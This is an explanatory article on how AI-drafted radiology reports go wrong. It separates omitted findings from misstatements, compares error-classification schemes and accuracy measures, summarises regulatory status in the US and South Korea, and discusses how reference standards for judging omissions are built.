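# Omission versus misstatement in AI-generated medical image reports

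## How AI drafts an imaging report, and the ways it can be wrong

Radiologists, doctors who specialise in reading medical images, write reports on X-rays and scans for the clinicians who ordered them. Vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and produce text, can now draft these reports. Usually, a radiologist then checks, edits and signs the draft.

An AI-drafted imaging report is made up of findings. Each finding is one clinical observation, normal or abnormal, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) or "no pneumothorax" (no air in that same space). A draft can be wrong by omission, when it leaves out a finding that belongs in the report, or by misstatement, when it includes something false. *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists omitted abnormalities among the main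 safety concerns, along with two kinds of misstatement, invented content and negation errors.

### What a report contains

Layouts vary from hospital to hospital, but four parts recur. Take an invented case. A 34-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain on the right side of his chest, and his X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, which can collapse the lung if it grows. The radiologist writes:

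> Indication: Sudden right-sided chest pain, short of breath.
>
> Comparison: None.
>
> Findings: Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No rib fracture.
>
> Impression: Small right pneumothorax.

The indication gives the reason for the examination and the question the clinician wants answered. The comparison section lists any earlier images the radiologist consulted. The findings section describes the image region by region. The impression condenses those findings into a conclusion and may be the only part a busy clinician reads closely.

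Leaving out a relevant statement of absence, which radiologists call a pertinent negative, is also an omission. If the X-ray had been normal, for example, "no pneumothorax" would have answered the clinician's question.

Omissions are easier to notice in a structured report, where a missing entry leaves a blank field, than in free text, where nothing marks the missing item. Huang and colleagues advise developers to choose the report format before designing the model, because the format constrains the design.

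### How a model turns an image into text

The earliest systems, from 2015 and 2016, used one network to turn the image into numbers and a second to turn those numbers into words. Huang and colleagues trace the development from these systems to foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Most research has used flat images such as X-rays. CT and MRI are harder because the model has to combine many slices and needs more computing power.

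A current drafting model typically has three parts. The image encoder cuts the X-ray into small patches and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The projector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model takes them in, together with any accompanying text such as the indication, and writes the draft one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one, often the likeliest, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. For an image $x$, accompanying text $c$ and a draft made of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the probability of the whole draft is

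$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x,c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x,c).$$

Suppose the draft is about to describe the space around the lung, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 as the next word and "Small" 0.30. The software selects "No", and the sentence becomes "No pneumothorax", with no mention in the draft of the 0.30 probability for "Small".

Developers get these probabilities by training the model on an archive of images and the reports that radiologists wrote about them. They adjust the model to minimise $-\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x,c)$ over the archived reports, which makes the radiologists' words more probable. Because this rewards agreement with past wording, a model that leaves out old rib fractures scores well if the radiologists at that hospital seldom mention them. In its basic form, the sum also gives every token the same weight, so the "no"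 before "pneumothorax" counts as much as a comma.

Commercial developers elaborate on this recipe. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe three stages in building a research model at the company Harrison.ai:

1. They adapted an existing language model to radiology by training it on reports.
2. They trained the image encoder on about six million pairs of images and reports by contrastive learning, which pulls the vector for an image towards the vector for its true description and away from those for false ones. The false descriptions became harder to tell from the true one as training went on (a left pneumothorax offered in place of a right one would be a hard case).
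3. They trained the combined model on questions and answers built from real cases, and oversampled rare conditions so that common ones would not dominate.

When the finished model writes a report, the company also applies a method meant to reduce invented content, and other models may contribute to the draft. A finding can therefore be lost at several points. The encoder may not capture it, the projector may degrade it, the language model may produce the customary phrase instead, or a later component may remove it. Mall and colleagues do not disclose the internal architecture, so an outsider who has only a faulty draft is unlikely to be able to tell where the error arose.

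### One X-ray, four errors

In the earlier example of the man with the pneumothorax, the radiologist's text serves as the reference report, which evaluators compare drafts against. Four models each draft a findings section from his X-ray.

Model A produces "No pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No rib fracture." The report omits the pneumothorax. If tests find no sign that the model had usable information about the pneumothorax, this is a missed finding. This could easily happen because the edge of a partly collapsed lung is a thin line, and many systems shrink the X-ray before encoding it.

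Model B's draft includes the pneumothorax but adds "Right chest tube in place". No tube appears in the image or the record, so this is a fabricated finding. The term covers invented abnormalities, devices and earlier examinations. This patient has no previous X-ray, so "unchanged since the previous X-ray" would also be a fabricated finding. Archived reports often include such comparisons, and a model trained on them can produce one even when there is no earlier image.

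Model C produces "No pneumothorax", which is a false negation, a statement that a finding is absent when it is present. For this patient, it is arguably worse than omitting the finding, because it answers the clinician's question wrongly. Misstatements also include real findings described incorrectly, for example with the wrong side or size. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported that Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, found them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

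Model D produces exactly the same text as Model A: "No pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No rib fracture." But when researchers ask Model D directly whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax, it reliably answers yes for X-rays like this one and no for normal ones. Or they detect the pneumothorax with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Either result makes Model D's error a selective omission. The term also covers omissions that depend on something other than how visible the finding is, as when a model reports pneumothoraces in younger patients but leaves out equally visible ones in older patients. It does not imply intent.

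A report reads the same whether the model missed a finding or detected it and left it out. Rereading the draft or comparing it with the reference report therefore cannot show which happened. Finding the cause requires examining the model's internal activations, its answers to direct questions, or its output across many patients.

The man in the emergency department gets a draft that omits his pneumothorax either way, but the difference matters to whoever has to fix the model. Sharper images or more training examples might fix Model A but would probably do little for Model D, where the fault is in how the model turns what it encodes into text.

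In practice, omissions and false negations can be hard to tell apart. If Model A's report had ended with the impression "No acute abnormality", it would have implied that there was no pneumothorax without mentioning one. Whether that counts as an omission or a false negation depends on the rules used to classify errors.

The two broad kinds of error also have to be checked differently. Louis Blankemeier, who heads the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that the radiologist's new job is quality control, meaning editing and reviewing statements. A radiologist can check a statement about a nonexistent chest tube against the image. To find a pneumothorax missing from the draft, however, the radiologist has to read the X-ray afresh. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking, discourages this.

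### Four measures of accuracy

One draft can show what an error looks like, but evaluators need counts from many drafts to judge a model. As an invented example, suppose a model drafts reports for 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a pneumothorax.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft includes a pneumothorax | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Draft does not include one | 20 | 855 | 875 |
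| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real pneumothoraces that the drafts report, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Researchers who evaluate text call this recall. Specificity is the share of X-rays without a pneumothorax whose drafts do not report one, here 855 of 900, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of reported pneumothoraces that are real, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent.

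Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the drafts would contain 16 true reports of pneumothorax and 49 false ones, and precision would fall to about 25 percent.

Overall accuracy, the share of all X-rays that the drafts get right, is a poor guide. The model in the table reaches 93.5 percent, but a normal template, a fixed report written without seeing the image that states only normal findings, would reach 90 percent on the same X-rays with a sensitivity of zero.

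Low precision suggests fabricated findings, while low recall can reflect findings that the drafts omit or deny. The 20 failures in the table could be 12 drafts that don't mention a pneumothorax and 8 that deny one, but recall would be 80 percent however they were divided. Recall also cannot show in how many of the 12 omissions the model had information about the pneumothorax but left it out.

Higher sensitivity often comes with lower specificity. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a comparison of how well AI-generated reports and radiologists' reports identified X-rays with abnormalities that called for referral. The AI reports had a sensitivity of 81.2 percent, against 59.4 percent for the radiologists' reports, and a specificity of 81 percent, against 93.6 percent. The AI reports caught more of these X-rays but raised false alarms on about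 three times as large a share of the X-rays without such abnormalities.

False alarms add up when one draft covers many findings. If software checks for 100 findings with 99 percent specificity for each, its draft for a normal X-ray would contain one false abnormality on average. Sham Sokka of the imaging company DeepHealth told Palmer that software that detects a single condition has mostly needed proof of sensitivity, while software that writes whole reports must also be highly specific. Blankemeier told her that testing every possible finding separately would be infeasible.

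### Regulatory status in December 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its breakthrough device designation to at least three drafting products in 2026. The first was Cognita CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray findings for radiologists to finalise. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reported that designation on March 5. Aidoc (2026) announced the designation of First Read on June 25. Aidoc is designing First Read to draft text on more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026), but the designation covers only four, all life-threatening. *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts* (Yesil, 2026) reported the third designation, for drafting software from Harrison.ai, on December 1.

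Palmer explains that breakthrough designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, more flexible trial designs where appropriate, and priority in review. It does not give the company permission to sell the device. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16 percent of designated devices have received marketing authorisation. The same announcement labels the drafting software investigational, and Aidoc's announcement labels First Read the same way.

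When Palmer wrote in late June, the FDA had not authorised any product that drafts reports directly from images, and no authorisation since then is known. Companies cannot sell these products in the United States without FDA authorisation, but radiology practices already use some of them in research studies that ethics boards have approved.

Two other kinds of product are easy to confuse with these. DeepHealth's FDA-cleared chest X-ray software is also based on a foundation model, but it detects and locates abnormalities and leaves the report to the radiologist (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). HOPPR's Presto, already on sale, does draft reports. It collects findings from other AI models that the practice has chosen and puts them in the radiologist's own template (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting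 in Radiology Workflows*). An omission should be easier to trace with this design, provided the practice keeps each model's output.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline for generative AI medical devices in early 2025, the first in the world according to *South Korea issues world's first generative AI medical device guideline* (Chu, 2025). On April 1, 2026, the ministry approved Soombit AI's AIRead-CXR as a Class 3 device. The developers trained it on about 14 million chest X-ray images and reports, and it drafts text on at least 57 kinds of finding in one or two seconds, according to *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보* (백, 2026).

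Korean specialists have been more cautious than the regulator. For a 2025 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology surveyed 20 radiologists who had tried an earlier drafting tool on 60 cases. According to a summary by jryoungw in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, they reached positive agreement only on the tool's reliability for health screening and on its use for screening in hospitals where a radiologist validates each report.

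A second approval, for Deepnoid's M4CXR, followed in June 2026. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) describes the trial behind it, a retrospective study at several hospitals. The trial found that the rate of incorrect diagnoses was no worse in the software's drafts than in radiologists' reports. That rate apparently counts an omitted pneumothorax and an invented one alike.

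## Rules for sorting an error in an AI draft

People who evaluate AI drafts use "omission" to mean different things. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, defines omission errors as missed findings that matter clinically, and commission errors as unsupported findings added to the report. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists omission as a kind of hallucination. *RadCoT*, a study of software that checks reports for errors, puts omissions and insertions in the same category. Comparing omission rates across these sources is therefore of little use.

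Radiologists' own classifications raise a different problem, because many of their categories are causes of error. For example, the 12 types of human error that the radiologists Kim and Mansfield identified include satisfaction of search, in which a reader stops looking after spotting the first abnormality, and nobody can tell from the text of a draft whether that happened.

### Five questions

A reviewer can sort most errors by taking one finding at a time and answering these questions in order:

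1. Is the finding on the image? If it is a statement of absence, is it true, and does it answer the clinical question?
2. Does the draft mention the finding anywhere, in the body or the impression?
3. If so, does the draft affirm it, deny it or describe it wrongly?
4. Would the error change the patient's treatment or follow-up?
5. Is there evidence from outside the draft about the cause?

The answers to the first three give a code for the text.

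| On the image? | In the draft | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Affirmed correctly | No error |
| Yes | Not mentioned | Omission, unless leaving it out is legitimate |
| Yes | Denied | Misstatement (false negation) |
| Yes | Affirmed with the wrong side, size, severity or certainty | Misstatement (wrong description) |
| No | Affirmed | Misstatement (fabricated finding) |
| No | Denied | No error |
| No | Not mentioned | No error, unless the clinical question called for a statement of absence, in which case omission |

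Reviewers are likely to disagree most about question 4. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, inserting up to seven errors per version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists independently compared each version with the original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. Across all readings, they logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29 percent significant. A reviewer who answers yes to question 4 should therefore note what would change, such as a chest tube not placed or a follow-up scan not booked, so that a colleague can disagree with something specific.

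The meanings of severity labels also vary. Corbière and colleagues reserve "critical" for findings that need the most urgent action. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), "critical" means a report contradicts itself, which damages a clinician's trust in it whether or not the patient is in danger.

The answer to question 5 goes in a separate column, which starts as "unknown". *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* divides reporting into two steps, detecting abnormalities on the image and documenting them. A finding can be lost at either step, as with Models A and D in the earlier example. A reviewer who has only the models' drafts therefore codes both errors as "omission" and leaves the cause as "unknown".

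The label changes from "unknown" to "missed finding" only after tests have found no sign that the model had usable information. It changes to "selective omission" only if a probe, direct questions to the model or a comparison across patients supports that. A comparison across patients justifies the label for the group, not for any one draft. For example, if a model leaves out pneumothoraces more often in older patients, it would probably have missed some of those pneumothoraces at any age.

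### Hard cases

A draft that reads "No pneumothorax" when there is one both omits a real finding and makes a false statement. Published schemes classify this error differently. The instructions in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) define an omission as a condition with an image-evidence score of at least 0.6 that the report does not affirm, so a denial counts as an omission. *Beyond Scalar Scores* gives "no pneumothorax" a separate label, negation. *ReXErr-v1*, a dataset of chest X-ray reports with errors inserted on purpose, also has a separate category for false negation. Corbière and colleagues, whose software compares reports finding by finding, count a conflict between present and absent as one error, not as an omission plus an unsupported finding.

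When a draft states a wrong finding in place of the real one, counting this as one error seems right, since the radiologist has one sentence to correct. It belongs with the misstatements because the radiologist can check that sentence against the image. The reviewer should also note that the real finding is missing, so that anyone calculating recall can count it as missed.

General denials are harder to sort. Corbière and colleagues treat a negative statement as denying only what it names, so "no bowel obstruction" does not deny colitis. Applied strictly, that rule would make "No acute abnormality" an omission of the pneumothorax. But a clinician who reads only that line will conclude there is no pneumothorax, so "false negation, implied" is probably the better code. The same line does not deny an old rib fracture, because an old fracture is not acute.

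A missing pertinent negative is easy to overlook because the image shows no abnormality and the draft doesn't mention one. Its importance depends on the indication for the scan. On a CT scan for a suspected clot in the lungs, Corbière and colleagues rank the loss of "no pulmonary embolism" as critical, while a statement of absence that answers no clinical question is routine. They point out that *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) grades only abnormal findings, so its method cannot record this error. Before coding an error as a missing pertinent negative, the reviewer has to check that the scan shows no clot, because if there is one, the draft has omitted the embolism itself.

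Sometimes a finding appears in the body of the draft but not in the impression. *RadCoT* classes this as a discrepancy between findings and impression, separate from omission, and gives the example of a liver cyst that the impression leaves out. This is sensible, since the finding is in the report. The discrepancy is usually harmless for a simple cyst but may be serious for a pneumothorax, because the clinician may read only the impression. The system evidently produced the finding at some point, which is a clue to the cause. The label "selective omission" is still not justified, because the report includes the finding and separate components may have written the two sections.

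Wrong-side errors can lead to surgery on the wrong side of the body. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* cites a case in which a patient lost their only functioning kidney. If the image shows a left pleural effusion and the draft reports a right one, it is better to count one misstatement of side, as Corbière and colleagues do. A reviewer who sorts everything into omissions and additions could count two errors, a missing left effusion and an invented right one. Corbière and colleagues also count one misstatement when the draft puts a finding in the wrong part of the correct organ, but they treat a finding in another organ as a different finding.

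When a draft mentions a finding but gets its certainty wrong, the error is a misstatement. The draft may turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", or a definite pneumothorax into a possible one. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* has an error type for the second case, strong evidence described in uncertain language, but none for the first. Stating a possible finding as certain is not fabrication as long as the image raises the possibility, but it can still change care, for instance by leading to treatment where the radiologist would have asked for another scan. Reviewers need to look for these errors themselves, because according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, an assessment of the drafting model RadVLM, automatic measures of text similarity can give high scores to fluent drafts that reverse sides or misstate certainty.

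Identifying an invented comparison requires the patient's record, since the image alone cannot show whether an earlier examination exists. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a study in emergency patients, the model Lingshu produced comparison statements for a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort. The study marks these hallucinations in a different colour from false positives and false negatives. If a draft correctly reports a pneumothorax but says "small right pneumothorax, unchanged" for a patient with no previous X-ray, the comparison is a fabricated finding and the only error. If there was an earlier X-ray and the pneumothorax has grown since, "unchanged" is a wrong description. *ReXErr-v1* describes references to nonexistent earlier examinations as easier to detect than false predictions or omissions, which often go unnoticed.

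The last hard case is a true finding that the reference report lacks. Corbière and colleagues treat findings the reference doesn't mention as absent, so an extra abnormality in the draft counts as unsupported even if it is real. Software that compares only the two texts has little alternative. A reviewer with the image should go back to question 1. If the image shows the finding, the draft is right and the reference omitted it. The emergency study had CT scans to help with such decisions. In a 79-year-old man with breathlessness, CT confirmed thickened tissue between the lung lobules that was unclear on the X-ray. A reviewer who has neither image nor scan should write "not in reference" and leave open whether the finding is an error.

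### One draft under several schemes

ReXVal is a small dataset that many researchers use to test automatic scoring of reports. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, took 50 chest X-ray studies and gave six radiologists four candidate reports for each. The radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories:

- false prediction of a finding
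- omission of a finding
- incorrect location or position
- incorrect severity
- mention of a comparison that is not in the reference
- omission of a comparison that describes a change

Yu and colleagues retrieved the candidates from an archive of hospital reports, choosing the ones that scored as most similar to the reference on four automatic measures. The candidates are therefore radiologists' text about other patients, not AI output. They are also fairly close to the reference, so the dataset may provide little evidence about drafts that differ widely from it.

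Take an invented case to see how the choice of scheme affects the totals. A 61-year-old woman has fallen off a ladder, and her doctor wants to know whether she has broken a rib. She has no earlier X-rays. The reference report, which the image fully supports, reads:

> Small left pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. Possible pneumonia in the right lower lobe. 12 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. No rib fracture.

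The AI draft reads:

> No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion. Right lower lobe pneumonia. Heart size normal, unchanged since the previous X-ray.

The first scheme in the table counts only missing statements as omissions, as the five questions do. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) similarly separates omissions from sentence errors. The last column applies the definitions in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* to each finding, assuming that the pneumothorax and the nodule both score at least 0.6.

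| Error in the draft | Only missing statements are omissions | ReXVal categories | *Multimodal Error Detection* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax denied | Misstatement | Omission | Omission |
| Effusion on the wrong side | Misstatement | Location | Not covered |
| Possible pneumonia made certain | Misstatement | No category | Not covered |
| Nodule not mentioned | Omission | Omission | Omission |
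| "No rib fracture" not mentioned | Omission | Omission | Not covered |
| Previous X-ray invented | Misstatement | Comparison | Not covered |
| Omissions out of all errors | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

So the same four lines of draft have an omission share of 33, 60 or 100 percent. Even the ReXVal column involves some judgement. It has no category for a denial, so the denied pneumothorax goes under omission, the closest category. The missing "No rib fracture" counts only if the radiologist treats a normal statement as a finding.

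The ReXVal dataset gives the number of errors in each category, but as *ReEvalMed* (2025) notes, the radiologists gave no explanations. Nobody can now tell which omissions were findings the draft didn't mention and which were findings it said were absent. *ReEvalMed* also measured agreement among the six radiologists' counts, and for some counts the average correlation between pairs of radiologists was close to zero.

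Researchers have nonetheless reused ReXVal's six error categories. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) uses RadEval, a larger dataset of 148 chest X-rays with three annotated candidate reports for each, which adds a seventh category for poor language. False predictions and omissions are the most frequent errors in RadEval, though some of the omissions may well be denials that a finding is present.

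In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked with physicians to define 12 error types and grade their clinical risk as low, medium or high. They then used the list to analyse the output of three models, DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent, on 685 expert-annotated chest X-ray cases. Their summary measure, CREST, weights errors by risk, so a draft with one dangerous error can score worse than a draft with several trivial ones.

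The sorting rules matter more when errors are weighted by risk. Suppose low-, medium- and high-risk errors count for 1, 2 and 3 points (these weights and the risk grades below are invented). In the ladder case, the denied pneumothorax is high risk, the wrong-side effusion and the missing nodule are medium, and the other three errors are low, for a total of 10 points. If only missing statements count as omissions, omissions account for 3 of the 10 points. Counting the denied pneumothorax as an omission too raises that to 6.

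The three approaches also grade seriousness by different things. Guan and colleagues grade the type of error, Corbière and colleagues grade the finding, and ReXVal's radiologists judged each error individually. Grading by type is probably the most consistent but also the crudest, because naming the wrong side matters far more for a collapsed lung than for a healed rib. Grading by finding captures that difference. Only someone judging the individual error can consider everything about the patient, and ReXVal's correlations suggest how much such judgements vary.

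### When leaving a finding out is legitimate

Radiologists do not report everything they can see, so leaving out a visible finding is an omission only if the finding belonged in the report. American College of Radiology frameworks rank findings by how urgently they need action, from immediately life-threatening to incidental (noticed by chance while looking for something else). Corbière and colleagues adapted these into four tiers. A benign finding that needs follow-up, such as a 7 mm gallbladder polyp, is in the third tier, "notable", and leaving it out is a significant error. The lowest tier, "routine", includes minor statements that something is normal, the expected results of past treatment, and listed findings that are too small to need follow-up.

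Leaving out a low-ranked item can still be an error. Corbière and colleagues excuse a missing routine statement only if it reports a normal finding, because hospitals differ in which normal findings they include. They count a missing abnormality below the size limit for follow-up as an error, but not as a significant one. More lenient reviewers can accept the omission of an abnormality if it needs no action in this patient, has not changed and is irrelevant to the clinical question, and if the hospital's radiologists would normally leave it out too.

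The importance of an incidental finding depends largely on the patient. Baharoon and colleagues consider age, the indication and rules drawn from clinical guidelines when they assess a report. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta is worth mentioning in a 35-year-old but unremarkable in an 85-year-old.

Chronic findings need the same care. A radiologist might reasonably leave an old healed rib fracture out of the report on a 70-year-old with a cough. But in an infant, healed rib fractures can be evidence of abuse, so leaving them out would be a grave error. In RadMatch's worked example, the two reports differ on whether wear in the thoracic spine is stable or worsening, and the difference does not count as significant.

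Leaving "unchanged" out of a draft can be an omission, depending on why the patient was imaged. ReXVal's sixth category counts a missing comparison only if the comparison would have described a change. That works for a scarred lung that has looked the same for ten years. But if the patient came for a check on a known nodule, "unchanged" answers the clinical question, and a draft without it has omitted a pertinent finding.

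When a reviewer accepts an omission, they should record it as "legitimately unreported" instead of deleting the row. If a model leaves healed fractures out of women's reports but not out of comparable men's reports, investigators will need those rows as evidence about the cause.

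## Deciding what the report should have said

The first of the five questions, whether a finding is on the image, must be answered independently of the draft. A reviewer can check each statement in the draft against the image, but to count omissions she needs a list of what the report should have contained, made by someone who read the image without relying on the draft.

Precision and recall have the same asymmetry. Suppose a draft reports five abnormalities and the reviewer confirms four of them. Its precision is 80 percent, whatever else the image shows. Its recall is 100 percent if the image shows only those four abnormalities, and 40 percent if it shows ten.

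### Where the list can come from

| Standard | Cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | Almost none, since it already exists | Lacks findings the radiologist missed or thought irrelevant |
| Second reader | One more reading per image | Reflects one person's thresholds |
| Consensus panel | Three or more readings, plus discussion | A majority vote discards what only one reader saw |
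| Later CT or pathology | Low if the patient had the test anyway | Covers only patients who needed the test, and CT shows things an X-ray cannot |
| Pixel-level labels or boxes | The most reading time per image | Covers only a fixed list of findings |

The original report is the usual reference because it is free. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested how well it matches the image on 500 studies from CheXpert, a public dataset of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the majority decided each label. Another radiologist labelled the reports' impression sections without seeing the images, and any condition the impression didn't mention counted as absent. The panel found an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and in 101 of those the report label was negative.

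Not all of these were mistakes. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements explained that intensive care reports often leave out an enlarged heart unless something has changed, and some reports mentioned it in the findings section but not in the impression. The panel also missed findings. In 65 studies the report noted a pleural effusion and the panel did not, partly because the reporting radiologist had earlier films and could recognise a "trace residual" effusion that looked like nothing on a single film.

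*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) also found disagreement in both directions. Of 1,000 chest X-rays, 239 had reports that counted as normal although image reviewers disagreed, and 194 had abnormal reports although the reviewers found nothing abnormal. Disagreement seems less common for narrower questions. Huhtanen and colleagues checked the original reports on 1,006 bone and joint X-rays and found 67 missed findings and 32 overcalls, according to their published *Correction*.

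A second reader catches some of what the first one missed, but also introduces new disagreements. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the earlier reports. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports on 26 percent of scans and with their own on 32 percent. A second reader can also increase false positives. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists' mean sensitivity in a lung screening trial rose from 77.5 to 90.8 percent when they had a radiographer's marks available while reading CT scans, but their average number of false positives per scan rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

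Panels reduce this noise, but how much depends heavily on how they settle disagreements. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays. They measured how well the two panels agreed under three rules for settling disagreements, on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

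| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Present if any reader saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are different because readers disagree about them mostly when someone overlooks one. Once one reader pointed out a fracture, the others almost always accepted it. A majority vote excludes a fracture that only one of the three readers saw from the standard. A draft that omits the fracture then loses no marks, while a draft that reports it appears to contain a fabricated finding. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the readers disagreed about where mild becomes abnormal, and using the most sensitive reader's judgement helps less than discussion does.

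Discussion takes a lot of work, since each of these panels could need up to nine readings of one image. The radiologists commented anonymously so that a dominant colleague would not sway the rest. Two panels can agree and still be wrong, since both can overlook the same faint nodule.

CT can settle some of these arguments, but it can also reveal a finding, such as a 4 mm nodule, that no radiologist could have seen on the X-ray. It would be unfair to count that as an omission in a draft written from the X-ray. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, therefore counted a CT finding only if readers judged it visible on the paired X-ray. They allowed at most two days between the examinations for conditions that change quickly, such as pneumothorax, and 14 days for others. This is probably the fairest way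 to use CT for counting omissions, but it brings back the human judgement that CT was supposed to replace, and because the readers decided together, nobody could measure how well they agreed. All 940 patients had also needed a CT scan, so serious disease was probably more common among them than among people who only get an X-ray.

Pathology, the examination of tissue, is even more reliable but applies to fewer findings. It can confirm a cancer but not a small effusion, and it doesn't show whether the cancer was visible earlier. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms from 729 confirmed cancer cases and classified the cancers as missed, visible but not enough to act on, or invisible. They knew the diagnosis, which invites hindsight bias. In a study that Brady cites, reviewers found signs of cancer on 41 percent of earlier mammograms when reading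 blind and on 75 percent when they knew what came later.

Labels that mark where a finding is, by outlining its pixels or drawing a box around it, help detect answers that are right by luck. Basar and colleagues gave the software no credit if it reported a nodule but put the box in the wrong place. However, they required only one correct box per type of finding, so a second nodule could go unreported without counting as a miss. Location labels also take a lot of work to make. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, six radiologists each went through every slice of 229 CT examinations to look for only 16 conditions. A free-text draft can omit a condition that isn't on such a list, and the labels would not reveal the omission.

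Budgets often determine how evaluators decide what a report should have said. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested the software on 5,042 CT scans for clots in the lungs. Staff and money were short, so experts reread only the 93 scans that the software flagged and a random 107 of the rest. For its estimates on the full set, the study assumed that every negative scan nobody had reread was truly negative. That assumption matters because each clot among the 107 would represent about 46 among all the scans the software passed as clear.

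### When silence counts as absence

RadMatch, like much other software that compares a draft with a reference report, treats findings the reference doesn't mention as absent. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, tested this assumption on 332 chest X-rays from CheXpert. They counted a finding as present if either of two radiologists thought it was definitely or probably there. The original reports did not mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and 16 of 142 pleural effusions. A stricter panel might have rejected some of these, since one radiologist's judgment was enough to count a finding.

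This comparison assumes that all 142 effusions are real and, for simplicity, that the reports affirm 126 of them and omit the other 16. Model E's drafts include all 142, while Model F's include only the 126 that the reports affirm. Neither model's drafts include any false effusions.

| | Precision against the reports | Recall against the reports | Precision against the images | Recall against the images |
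|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model F | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |

Scoring the models against the reports gives 16 "fabrications" to the model that made no errors and a perfect score to Model F, which made 16 omissions. A developer relying on these scores would choose Model F.

Training can introduce the same mistake. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted mentions of an enlarged heart from 30 percent of the training reports known to mention one, then trained a model to prefer one version of a report over another. When the training treated hearts that a report didn't mention as normal, the model's sensitivity was 68 percent, compared with 77 percent with intact reports. When it treated them as unknown, sensitivity was 78 percent, compared with 80 percent with intact reports.

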